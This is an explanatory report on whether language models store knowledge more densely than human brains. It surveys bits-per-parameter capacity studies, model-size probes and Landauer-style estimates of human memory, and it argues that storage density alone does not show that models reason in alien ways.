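# Does denser knowledge storage in language models imply different internal algorithms?

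## The argument and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to predict the next word by training on an enormous amount of text. It also learns a great many facts, such as the capitals of countries and the plots of minor novels, which it stores in the strengths of the connections inside its neural network. People seem to store much of what they learn in a similar way, in the strengths of the synapses between brain cells. Models have far fewer connections than brains but can recite far more facts than people can, so they seem to store more facts per connection.

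Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, made the best-known version of this argument. In a television interview, CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023), he put the biggest chatbots at about a trillion connections and the human brain at about 100 trillion. Yet the chatbot knows far more than any viewer, he said, which suggests "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". Hamilton (2023), in *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter*, reports that he made a similar point in May. He estimated that such models have 500 billion to a trillion connections, said OpenAI's GPT-4 had "hundreds of times more" knowledge than any single human, and wondered whether it had a "much better learning algorithm". At an October panel recorded by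 CBMM (2023), a brain and AI research centre at MIT, he added that new developments in AI may no longer reveal much about the brain.

In 2025 Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, took up a narrower version of the puzzle and asked how language models remember so many more facts than a person does. GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters by the best public estimate, while the brain has some 100 trillion connections, each probably more complicated than a connection in an artificial network. Newman suggested, as one possible answer, that models learn in a shallower way, which makes storage compact but leaves them less able to apply what they have learned creatively. This extends Hinton's point about how much models store to how they think.

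In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2024) uses the same numbers to pose a dilemma. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has about a thousandth as many parameters as the brain has connections, and many people take the neuroscience to mean that each connection is worth thousands of parameters. By that count, GPT-3 should know and do less than a hundred-thousandth of what a brain does, which Gwern finds hard to believe. Gwern finds a thousandth more plausible, but that would mean brains use their connections very wastefully.

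Some people take the gap as a sign that models work in ways foreign to us. Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. Language models store more information per connection than human brains do.
2. The difference is large and real, so better measurement would not make it vanish.
3. Only a different algorithm could produce such a difference.
4. Therefore nobody can assume that a model reasons as a person does.

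The argument concludes only that human-like reasoning in models needs evidence of its own, not that models reason strangely. This conclusion could be true for reasons unrelated to storage, so a flaw in the premises would leave it unsupported without refuting it. Puzzles like the one in the second premise have been resolved before. In *Addendum to the Surprising Parameter Efficiency of Vision Models*, Beren (2024) withdrew a similar puzzle about image models after a year.

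### Bits, parameters and synapses

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, such as a fair coin toss. A choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits, so picking one option in eight carries three bits, and a stranger's birth month carries about 3.6. When the options are not equally likely, an outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so less likely outcomes carry more information. Researchers can use bits to measure how much a model knows. If a model starts with no idea when a thousand people were born and, after training, names the right month for all of them, it has gained about 3,600 bits.

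A parameter is a number in a neural network whose value is set by training. Most parameters are weights, or connection strengths. The network multiplies the signal from one unit by a weight before adding it to the input of the next. Computers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, but researchers can recover only about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter, according to *The Physics of Language Models*.

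A synapse is a connection between two neurons whose strength can change with experience. At a typical synapse, the sending cell releases a chemical that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire, and a stronger synapse has a larger effect. Hamilton gives the usual counts of roughly 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, or a little over a thousand synapses per neuron. Treating one synapse as equivalent to one parameter is only a convention, and Gwern's dilemma depends on a much higher ratio.

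"How much a system stores" has two meanings, and the argument can switch between them. Storage capacity is the most information a system can hold and give back. Stored content is the information it has learned and retained, which may be far less than its capacity. A one-terabyte disk holding a single photograph has a large capacity and very little content, but that doesn't mean it records data badly. Storage density, the number of bits per parameter or per synapse, can refer to either capacity or content, and a fair comparison has to use the same one for both systems.

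Hinton and Newman both compare content, and their figures, taken at face value, imply an enormous gap. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, reports Hinton as saying that models know a thousand times as much as a person. With a hundredth of the connections, a model would hold 100,000 times as much content per connection. Newman asked three chatbots to guess how many facts each side knows, and their estimates were a few million for an adult and a few billion for a leading model. Using his connection counts, that is about 55,000 times as many facts per connection. The rough agreement between the two ratios is weak evidence, because Hinton's multiple went from hundreds to a thousand between one report and the next, and Newman warned that the chatbots' estimates were mostly handwaving.

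Content also depends on how much experience a system has had. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) explained chatbots' knowledge partly by noting that thousands of identical copies can train on different data and then average their weight changes. This gives a single model far more experience than any person gets in a lifetime, however it stores what it learns.

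### How a language model is built and trained

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has an attention part and a feedforward part, and each part adds its result to the vectors it received.

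Attention moves information between positions in the text. The layer computes three shorter vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the token's query q with the key kⱼ of every position j up to and including its own. Each position gets a share aⱼ proportional to exp(q·kⱼ/√m), where m is the number of entries in the query, so better matches get larger shares. The shares add up to one, and the output is the sum of the values weighted by them, Σ aⱼvⱼ. In a sentence that begins "Marie Curie was born in", attention can carry information about the name to the word "in", where the model predicts the next word.

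The feedforward part, called the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector x by a table of weights W₁ to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple function σ that pushes negative entries to zero or close to it, and multiplies by a second table W₂ to return to the original length, so MLP(x) = W₂σ(W₁x). Each entry in the longer list is an artificial neuron. In the classic design, for vectors of length d, each layer has about 4d² weights in attention and about 8d² in the MLP, so the MLPs hold about two-thirds of the parameters in the layers. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

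A model starts training with random weights, so its first predictions are useless. The error on each token in the training text is its surprise in bits, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. If the next word is "Warsaw", the error is 6.6 bits if the model gave it a probability of 1 in 100, and 1 bit if the model gave it 1 in 2.

The remaining problem is which weights to change. In an interview with StarTalk (2026), Hinton began with a method that would be far too slow: nudge one connection, keep the change if the answer improves, and go on to the next of a billion connections. Backpropagation replaces this trial and error with calculus. It works backwards through the layers from the error at the output, computing for every weight at once how a small change would affect the error. Training then moves each weight w a small step in the direction that reduces the error,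 w ← w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the error and η sets the size of the step. Nobody enters facts or definitions by hand. Robert Wright writes in a book excerpt in Fortune (2026) that models begin with nothing remotely like a dictionary and end up with a system for representing what words mean.

### Three meanings of "different algorithm"

The third premise depends on the word "algorithm", which can refer to a learning rule, a storage format or a reasoning procedure.

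A learning rule is the procedure that changes parameters or synapses in response to experience. Language models use backpropagation. Nobody knows what rule the brain uses, but Hinton has a reason to expect a different one. In a conversation published by AIhub, he compared the brain's 100 trillion synapses with the roughly 10 billion times a person's eyes fixate on something in a lifetime, which leaves about ten thousand synapses per fixation. He told StarTalk that models have the opposite problem, with few connections and a huge amount of experience to pack into them. A learning rule that suits models may therefore not suit the brain.

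A storage format is the way learned information is laid out across parameters or synapses. Princeton's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* contrasts a lookup table, which keeps every item exactly, with lossy compression, which discards detail not needed for its purpose. In a lookup table, two slightly different recordings of one song might share almost no bits, while a compressed format has to use what the recordings have in common. Both formats could identify the song, but they would need very different amounts of space.

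A reasoning procedure is the series of steps that takes a system from a question to an answer. Hinton used chess as an example on StarTalk. The computer that beat Garry Kasparov in the 1990s searched millions of positions by brute force. AlphaZero, a later program from Google's DeepMind, searches far less and relies on what Hinton called good chess intuitions, much as a talented human player does.

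We can know how a network learns without knowing how it reasons. Hinton told CBS News that people designed the learning algorithm, which he likened to designing the principle of evolution, but that they do not really understand how the resulting networks do what they do. Systems with different learning rules may also reason in the same way. A small experiment from the 1980s, which Hinton described to Tom Mitchell on the podcast *Machine Learning*, illustrates this. Hinton turned some family trees into 112 statements, each consisting of a person, a relationship and a second person. He used backpropagation to train a tiny network on 104 of them to predict the second person from the first person and the relationship, and kept the other eight as a test.

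The network learned to represent each person with six numbers, and Hinton could tell that they stood for nationality, generation and branch of the family. It also learned rules. For example, an uncle belongs to the generation above, so given a person in generation two and the relationship "uncle", the network predicted someone in generation one. Researchers who worked on rule induction, in which a program searches for explicit logical rules, replied that their programs could learn this too, and Hinton agrees. The two kinds of program learn in quite different ways, but to find an uncle, both can look up the person's generation, move up one, and choose among the people there who fit. The match is not perfect, because the network's rules were probabilistic and could cope with exceptions that strict logic handles badly. But it would have been mostly wrong to conclude that the programs must reason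 differently just because they learned differently.

The numbered argument has the same gap. If "algorithm" in the third premise means the learning rule, the premise may well be true, but the conclusion about reasoning still does not follow. Hinton himself doubts that the brain uses backpropagation, but in the same StarTalk interview he said that the way AIs actually work is "quite like people".

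In this report, a procedure is alien if a person does not use it and would not guess it from the model's answers. Hinton used the word more broadly when he told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that it was as if aliens had landed and gone unrecognised "because they speak very good English". Brute-force search in chess is alien in the narrower sense, since no human player examines millions of positions and a list of winning moves need not reveal the method. A mistake, however, can come from familiar reasoning. Hinton gives the example of a riddle that describes a boat carrying a captain and 35 sheep, then asks for the captain's age. Many ten-year-olds answer 35, because it is the only number given and a plausible age for a captain. Models sometimes make the same mistake on similar riddles, and if they use the same shortcut, their reasoning is poor but not alien.

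## Measuring how many bits a language model stores

Nobody can count a model's stored facts by looking at its weights, and quizzing it about the real world gives a score, not a number of bits. A right answer might come from memory or from a good guess, and nobody knows how often the training text stated the fact. Researchers avoid both problems by inventing the facts. The procedure has four steps:

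1. Draw random facts from lists of known length, so that anyone can calculate how many bits they contain.
2. Train a network on them until its recall stops improving.
3. From the probabilities the network gives to the correct answers, calculate the fewest bits it must hold to recall that well.
4. Divide by the number of parameters.

The result measures capacity only if the data contain more information than the network can store. A big network that has learned a small dataset perfectly will score close to zero bits per parameter because the dataset is small, whatever the network's capacity. Researchers therefore repeat the measurement with more data, or with smaller networks, until the number of stored bits levels off.

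### A worked example with invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, set the pattern for these measurements. Their program invents a person by making six random choices, then writes a short biography in ordinary English. Each choice carries log₂ of the number of options:

| Attribute | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Birth date | 67,200 (12 months × 28 days × 200 years) | 16.04 |
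| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Field of study | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The biographies also mention the city where the person works, but this adds nothing, because it follows from the employer.

The model also has to learn which names are in the population. The program can make 160 million different names, so a name picked at random carries 27.3 bits. If the population is a million people, a model that has learned all their names still can't predict whose biography comes next. At best it gives each name a probability of one in a million, which leaves an error of 19.9 bits. Learning the names therefore gains the model 7.3 bits per person. This brings the total to about 55 bits per person, or about 55 million bits for the whole population. A network with 27.5 million parameters that recalled all of it would store 2 bits per parameter.

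Real networks recall imperfectly, and the calculation gives partial credit. If a model gives someone's true birth city a probability of one half, an error of 1 bit remains, so the model holds 6.6 of the 7.6 bits. For N people and P parameters, the general formula is

bits per parameter = N × [(log₂ N₀ − ℓ_name) + (log₂ S₀ − ℓ_value)] / P

where N₀ is the number of possible names, S₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes, and the two ℓ terms are the model's average errors in bits on the name and on the attributes. Only the words that carry facts count. Including stock phrases such as "was born on" would measure the model's English as well.

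The result is a minimum because a network needs different weights to recall different populations. If its weights had fewer possible settings than there were populations to distinguish, at least two populations would share a setting, and the network could not recall both correctly. This argument works only for random data, because a designer could build one fixed dataset into the network's architecture, leaving the weights nothing to store.

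### How training changes the figure

Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks based on GPT-2, with between 1 million and 500 million parameters. The populations ranged from 10,000 to 10 million people, and each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. The best networks stored between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter. Networks learned their dataset almost perfectly when storing all of it required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. The network's depth and width, the number of attributes and the length of their values made little difference.

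By this measure a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li believe is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. That comparison is much less secure than the capacity figure, because it assumes that the two sources, which they put at 20.5 billion words, contain less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word.

Across the 1,000 exposures, a network almost never saw the same biography twice, because the program had 50 sentence templates for each attribute and shuffled the order of the sentences. To test whether the networks could use what they had stored, Allen-Zhu and Li trained them further on questions about half of the people, such as when they were born, and then asked about the other half. The networks could answer questions about most of this information, though those filled to the limit lost some accuracy.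 When each person had only one fixed biography, the networks stored almost as many bits, but Allen-Zhu and Li had found in earlier work that such knowledge is nearly impossible to extract by asking questions. A count of bits can therefore include information that a model can reproduce but can't use to answer questions.

With only 100 exposures per fact, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter and depended more on the network's design. Removing the MLP layers cut capacity by a factor of more than 1.5 after 100 exposures, but made no difference after 1,000.

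Allen-Zhu and Li trained their networks with 16-bit numbers and then rounded every weight to 8 bits, which barely reduced the knowledge they stored. The rounded networks held about 2 bits per parameter, a quarter of the most that an 8-bit number can hold. Rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter, though a network trained from the start with 4-bit weights might store more.

Many large models use a "mixture of experts", in which each layer contains several alternative MLPs and sends each token to only one or a few of them. A version with 32 experts used less than 9% of its parameters on any one token, but its capacity divided by its total number of parameters fell by a factor of only 1.3. Storage capacity therefore depends far more on the total number of parameters than on the number used per token.

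Poor data reduced storage the most. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the useful biographies with seven times as much junk text about people from a population of 100 million, so large that the same person would rarely appear twice. The network learned almost nothing about these people, but after 100 exposures it held only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk, or roughly 0.05 bits per parameter. Even after 300 exposures, it held a third as much as a network given 100 exposures to clean data. Junk that repeated the same thousand people did no harm. Adding a special marker to the start of each useful biography, much like a web address that identifies a page as Wikipedia's, reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one.

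The useful knowledge stored per parameter differs about 40-fold between the best and worst of these conditions, even though the network design and learning rule are the same in all of them. Training data alone can therefore cause a large difference in stored content, which counts against the premise that only a different algorithm could.

### Random tokens, and telling memory from skill

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured storage using random strings instead of text. The strings were 64 tokens long, with each token drawn uniformly at random from a list of 2,048, so a token carries 11 bits and a string carries 704. Because the strings are unrelated, a network can predict one better than chance only if it has stored information about it. If its total loss on a string is 200 bits, it has stored the other 504.

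Morris and colleagues trained each network for a million steps on datasets of different sizes. The number of stored bits rose with the size of the dataset until it reached a plateau. For one network with 6.86 million parameters, the plateau was 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete strings, or 3.65 bits per parameter. The average was 3.51 bits per parameter for networks trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 for those trained with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision added only 9%. They summarise their results as about 3.6 bits per parameter. The study covers hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, but the capacity figure comes from networks with up to about 20 million parameters. They used the largest models to test predictions about whether an outsider can tell if a given text was in the training data.

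Ordinary text is harder to deal with, because a model can predict a sentence well without having memorised it. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that states the value of 2 to the power of 100. A model that gets this right may have stored the digits or may have learned to multiply. To separate the two, they compare the model with a reference model trained on much more text, which stands in for general knowledge of the language. The memorised part of a text x is

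max(0, log₂ p_model(x) − log₂ p_reference(x))

If the reference model's error on a sentence is 90 bits and the trained model's is 60, the trained model has memorised 30 bits of that sentence. Whatever both models can predict counts as generalisation.

On real text, the networks memorised individual passages until they were full. With more text than they could hold, they memorised less and began to predict unseen passages better. Morris and colleagues suggest that a full network has to save space by sharing information between examples, which pushes it to learn general patterns. With the largest datasets, the networks completed unseen passages word for word about as often as passages from their training data, so a verbatim completion was no longer evidence that a network had memorised the passage.

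Commercial models are well past this point. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Such a model has to use some of its capacity for grammar, arithmetic and everything else that helps it predict text. The 3.6 bits per parameter include all of this, so the space for facts must be smaller.

### Why the 2026 figures disagree

Four studies from 2026 used versions of these methods, and their results run from 0.5 to nearly 4 bits per parameter.

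Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a finished model and trained while the model's own weights stay fixed. They used the same random strings as Morris and colleagues. On a small model with 2.2 million parameters, adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, while training all the model's own weights gave 3.95. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the smallest type of adapter stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits. An adapter can act only through the frozen network around it, and how much it stores depends on where it is attached. On the small model, adapters attached to MLP layers held 1.5 times as much as equally large ones attached to attention layers. A trained model also starts with a higher error on random text because it was trained to predict language. The smaller Qwen model began with an error of 1,068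 bits per string, when blind guessing would give 704, and an adapter has to remove that excess before any of its stored bits count.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured only 0.785 bits per parameter. They needed a capacity figure for a study of grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and learns the general rule much later. Their networks had roughly 5,500 to 21,000 parameters and had to learn a random answer to each of several thousand random inputs. The training settings came from the grokking experiments and discourage memorisation. Dropout randomly switches off a fifth of certain units at each step, and strong weight decay keeps pulling every weight towards zero. Training ended once the error had gone 100 passes through the data without improving. Song and Ye present their figures as what the networks achieved, not as an upper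 limit for the design.

*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) measured storage using 100,000 random sequences of 100 ones and zeros, which the networks stored mainly in their MLP layers. One-layer networks stored about 0.5 bits per parameter, and twelve-layer networks stored about 1. Some sequences appeared far more often than others, as words do in real text. Going by the published settings, a twelve-layer network was trained on the most common sequence about 4 million times and the rarest about 40 times, so much of the data had few exposures. A sequence counted as memorised, and added 100 bits to the total, once the network predicted 90% of it correctly. In principle, 53 bits are enough to reach that accuracy, so this rule counts too many bits for some sequences and none for those just below the threshold.

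Nguyen and colleagues also found that networks learned new random sequences faster after memorising many others, and that their largest one-layer network could learn some new sequences after seeing them once. The 1,000 exposures in the biography experiments are therefore not a general requirement.

In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (October 2026), Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues fixed a set of facts and looked for the smallest network that could recall all of them. Each fact linked a subject and a relation to a random object, as in "Paris, capital of, France". They trained each network on every fact up to 40,000 times and used an automated search to choose the training settings.

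The paper's largest dataset had 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, or about 700,000 bits. The smallest successful network stored about 2.2 bits per parameter, and the range across the six largest datasets was 2.04 to 2.19. These figures include the embedding table, which holds a vector for each token. Every entity had its own token, so the table had about 316,000 parameters, while the attention and MLP layers had just 4,617. Counting only those layers would give about 150 bits per parameter, which is impossible when a computer stores each parameter in 16 or 32 bits. The paper's main result is that capacity grows exponentially with the length of the embedding vectors, but the number of vectors grows too, so the result does not mean that storage per parameter grows without limit.

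| Study | What the network learned | What counted as stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | All bits, including partial recall | 2 (1 after 100 exposures) |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | All bits, including partial recall | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random tokens, in adapters | All bits, including partial recall | 2.0 to 3.4 |
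| Song and Ye | Random answers | All bits, including partial recall | 0.785 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random ones and zeros | Sequences at least 90% correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random linked facts | Complete datasets only | 2.04 to 2.19 |

Differences in training explain much of the spread. Tan and colleagues found that measured capacity was 14% to 34% lower after 16,000 training steps than after 256,000, and it was still rising slowly in the longest runs. The choice of training settings can matter as much as the length. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and the number of examples per step, as some earlier studies had, they needed much bigger networks to store large datasets. These networks also no longer used regularities in the facts, such as "sibling of" working in both directions. Low figures like those of Song and Ye therefore reflect how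 the networks were trained more than how much they could hold.

The gap between 2 and 3.6 is harder to explain. Precision accounts for little of it, and extra training can't fully explain it, because Basareh and colleagues allowed 40 times as many exposures as Allen-Zhu and Li and still got about 2. They also required perfect recall, which probably lowered their result, since a network that missed a single fact failed. The data may also matter, because a network trained on biographies has to connect a name with a birthday however the text is worded, while a network trained on random strings only has to continue them. Nobody in these studies trained the same network on both kinds of data, so this is a guess.

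Even the parameter count depends partly on convention. Allen-Zhu and Li left out the parts of the embedding table that their biographies never used, so they counted 88 million parameters in the smallest GPT-2 instead of the usual 124 million. Counting all of them would have lowered that network's bits per parameter by almost a third. For well-trained networks, 2 to 4 bits per parameter is a reasonable summary, and less favourable training produces the lower figures.

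### From invented facts to real models

These figures measure capacity, and a real model may store much less. Commercial training data contain a lot of junk, and many facts appear in them only a few times. The chatbots that Newman consulted guessed that a leading model stores a few billion facts. If it stores 3 billion, each with as much information as an invented biography, spreading them over GPT-4's reputed 1.8 trillion parameters gives about 0.08 bits per parameter, or around 4% of the 2-bit capacity. The chatbots' guess would have to be far too low for such a model to be nearly full of facts.

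A better estimate would need the sizes of the leading models, which their makers rarely publish. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried to infer them from the facts the models can recall. Li argued that better training may help a model reason with fewer parameters, but no model can deduce the year an obscure museum opened. A model has to store such facts, so the number it can recall should indicate its size.

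Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty, from easy ones, such as the capital of Portugal, to hard ones, such as when a little-known institution was founded or what a little-known computer scientist works on. Li set the tiers using six reference models of increasing strength, so a tier-three question, for example, is one that the third model can answer and the second cannot. Li then tested 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. This trend can be used to estimate a closed model's size from its score.

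The first version of the paper estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters, and the number spread widely online. In *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, Benjamin and Lawrence later reran Li's code and found two errors that inflated the estimates.

The first error was in the scoring. Each wrong answer lost a point, so a model that guessed a lot could end up with a negative score in a tier. According to the paper, these negative scores were kept, but the code replaced them with zero. This mostly raised the scores of small models, which guess more, and made them look closer in knowledge to large ones. The line relating score to size therefore became too shallow, and a small difference in score produced too large a difference in estimated size. With the error, a score ten percentage points higher corresponded to a model 4.8 times as large, instead of 2.3 times.

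The second error was that 131 of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. For example, the only accepted answer to "Which country is Cape Simpson in?" was Greenland, although there are also Cape Simpsons in Alaska and Antarctica. About a quarter of the questions about researchers used names that several researchers share.

Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence do not believe that number either. They present it as evidence that the method is too sensitive to scoring choices to determine the size of any leading model.

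Li has since revised the paper and credited the critique. The new version doesn't penalise wrong answers, leaves out 89 faulty questions and estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Only two of the models used to fit the line have more than a trillion parameters, so estimates above that size are mostly extrapolation. The method can also underestimate the size of cautious models, because declining to answer now scores the same as not knowing. It gives an estimate of about 1.3 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 but only 236 billion for the later Opus 4.8, a drop that Li attributes to more frequent refusals.

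The probes sample too little of what a model knows to give a figure in bits per parameter. But some of their results agree with the laboratory work and don't depend on the disputed estimates. In mixture-of-experts models, knowledge tracks the total number of parameters more closely than the number active at once, though Benjamin and Lawrence think the published comparison exaggerates the difference. How often a fact is repeated in training also seems to matter. For the best-known places and institutions in Li's set, models got 73% of questions about names right but only 47% of those about founding years, presumably because a text about a famous bridge always includes its name but seldom the year it opened.

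Li also compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Newer models knew hardly more obscure facts than older ones of the same size, and Benjamin and Lawrence confirmed this in the original data under every variation they tried. But over a similar period, scores on GPQA Diamond, which tests reasoning on difficult science questions, rose by about 2 percentage points a month at a given model size.

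## Estimating how many bits a person remembers

Allen-Zhu and Li trained their networks on random facts until recall stopped improving. Researchers can't do this with people, so estimates of human memory are much cruder. Some researchers test what people recall and convert the scores into bits, which gives roughly a billion bits for a lifetime. Others count the brain's synapses and multiply by the number of bits each could hold, which gives several hundred trillion. The two estimates differ by a factor of almost 500,000 but could be compatible, because the tests measure stored content and the synapse counts measure something closer to storage capacity.

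### Landauer's billion bits

In 1986 Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, asked how much information an ordinary adult has learned and still remembers. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, explains that Landauer treated memory as a telephone line carrying information from the past to the future. He compared what goes into a person's memory with what comes out, as an engineer can do to work out how much a telephone line carries.

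Landauer reanalysed experiments, some of them his own, in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, nonsense syllables and short passages of music, then took a test minutes to days later. Many of the tests were true/false or multiple choice, so even a vague memory could be enough to pick the right answer. Often a second group took the same test without having seen the material. Their score measured how much people could guess, and the difference between the two groups' scores measured how much the first group had remembered. He then divided the amount remembered by the time people had spent studying.

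Turning a score into bits takes a further assumption. For picture recognition, according to Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Landauer imagined that memory gives each picture a random code. Suppose the codes are b bits long and someone has studied n pictures. The test shows an old picture beside a new one, and the person picks the one whose code is already in memory. Mistakes happen only when the new picture's code matches a stored one by accident, which forces the person to guess. Half of those guesses are wrong, so

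error rate = ½ × [1 − (1 − 2^−b)^n]

In a 1967 experiment by the psychologist Roger Shepard, people saw 612 pictures for about six seconds each. When then shown pairs of pictures, they picked the one they had seen before 98% of the time. An error rate of 0.02 with n = 612 gives b ≈ 13.9 bits per picture, or 2.3 bits per second of viewing.

Merkle reports that people in Landauer's experiments remembered very nearly two bits per second whether they were looking, reading or listening to music. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has about 1.5 billion waking seconds in 70 years. At two bits per second, that is 2.9 billion bits, or about 370 megabytes. Merkle gives the lifetime total as somewhat over a billion bits and thinks it is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten.

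This calculation assumes that people keep everything they could recall in the tests. Landauer therefore looked at rates of loss as well as rates of intake. If a person takes in r bits a year and loses a fixed fraction λ of the total each year, the amount left after T years is

C = (r/λ) × (1 − e^(−λT))

Two bits per waking second is about 42 million bits a year. A 70-year-old who forgot 1% a year would have 2.1 billion bits left, and one who forgot 5% a year would have about 0.8 billion. These loss rates are illustrations, but they show that slow forgetting hardly changes the order of magnitude. Fast forgetting soon after the last test would reduce the total more. If, by the end of the year, people had forgotten nine-tenths of what they could recall after a few days, the total could not be much above 0.3 billion bits.

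Two bits per second is probably too high as a lifetime average, because people in a memory experiment concentrate on new material, while much of an ordinary day repeats the day before. But the figure could also be too low, because Landauer did not measure skills such as riding a bicycle, and a multiple-choice test misses details of a picture that a person may remember but isn't asked about.

Landauer also considered how much information people need to perform as they do. He used a dictionary to estimate how many words Stanford students knew, and calculated that storing the sound of a word takes about 30 to 50 bits. Mollica and Piantadosi write that all of his estimates converged on about a billion bits. The sounds of even 40,000 words would take at most about 2 million bits, or 0.2% of that total.

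Landauer's billion bits are an estimate of how much a person has stored, not of how much they could store. In 1988 Hunter published a critique titled *Estimating human cognitive capacities*, and Landauer (1988) replied in *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* that he had not estimated capacities. Merkle later described the billion bits as the "functional capacity" of memory, as did Mollica and Piantadosi, and that phrase sounds like a limit. Landauer's method could not find a limit, because nobody in the experiments filled their memory. No one has seen a person's long-term memory reach a plateau like the networks'.

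### Memory for thousands of pictures

People can remember far more pictures than the 612 Shepard used. In 2008 Timothy Brady and colleagues showed people 2,500 pictures of objects, one after another, over several hours. Participants then saw pairs of pictures and picked the one they had seen before. They were right 92% of the time when the other picture showed a different kind of object, and 87% of the time when it showed the same object in a different state, such as a cabinet with its door open instead of closed.

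With n = 2,500 and an error rate of 0.08, the random-code formula gives 13.8 bits per picture. This is almost the same as the figure from Shepard's experiment, though people had four times as many pictures to remember. Mollica and Piantadosi note that this figure falls within Landauer's range of 10 to 14 bits per item, and that a later study of four- and six-year-olds gave 10.4 bits.

They describe Brady's result as an estimate that memory could encode 2^13.8 unique items, or about 14,000. This is the number of different codes that 13.8 bits can make, so it describes how finely a person can tell remembered pictures apart, not how many they can remember. The total for the experiment's 2,500 pictures is 2,500 × 13.8, or about 34,500 bits. That is under five kilobytes, far less than a computer would need to store the pictures, because a person can recognise a photograph of a cabinet without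 being able to redraw it.

The formula gives the fewest bits that would explain the score, so picture experiments set a minimum on what people store. That minimum rises as experimenters ask about finer details. For example, someone who can tell an open cabinet from a closed one must have stored something about the door, which 13.8 bits of random code do not include. No one knows how many bits a photograph of a cabinet gives a human viewer, whereas researchers knew how many bits the invented biographies contained.

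### A language in 1.5 megabytes

Mollica and Piantadosi estimated the size of one large body of knowledge that nearly every adult has, a native language. They used the same measure as for language models, which is uncertainty before learning minus uncertainty afterwards. They present the results as back-of-the-envelope figures, with a lower and an upper bound for each part of English.

| Kind of knowledge | Lower bound (bits) | Best guess (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
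|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Sounds of words | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| Meanings of words | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| How common words are | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Grammar | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
| Total | 794,318 | 12,481,447 | 40,762,894 |

The best guess of 12.5 million bits is about 1.5 megabytes. To learn that much in 18 years, a person would have to learn an average of about 1,900 bits about English a day.

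Most of the rows depend on the size of the vocabulary, which Mollica and Piantadosi put at 40,000 words and idioms. To estimate how many bits the sound of a word takes, they measured how improbable its sequence of sounds is under a simple statistical model of English words. A model based only on how common each sound is gave 43 bits per word. The figure dropped to 33, 24 and then 16 bits as the model used one, two and three preceding sounds. Since it was still falling, they guessed that 10 bits would be enough for a person who knows the patterns of English.

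Mollica and Piantadosi measured people's sense of how common words are by asking 251 people to choose the more common of two words, 190 times each. People were right 76.6% of the time. The researchers concluded that a person sorts words into about four levels of frequency, which takes 2 bits per word. Allowing for lucky guesses between words on the same level might halve the bits per word, but the estimated total for English would fall by only 0.3%.

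Grammar takes little space. Mollica and Piantadosi counted the ways to group a sentence's words into pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. A three-word sentence has two possible groupings, so identifying the right one takes 1 bit. An 11-word sentence has 16,796, which takes 14 bits. The total for 111 textbook sentences, meant to cover the main constructions of English, was 697 bits. Their upper bound doubles the number of constructions, and grammar still takes fewer bits than the meanings of five words.

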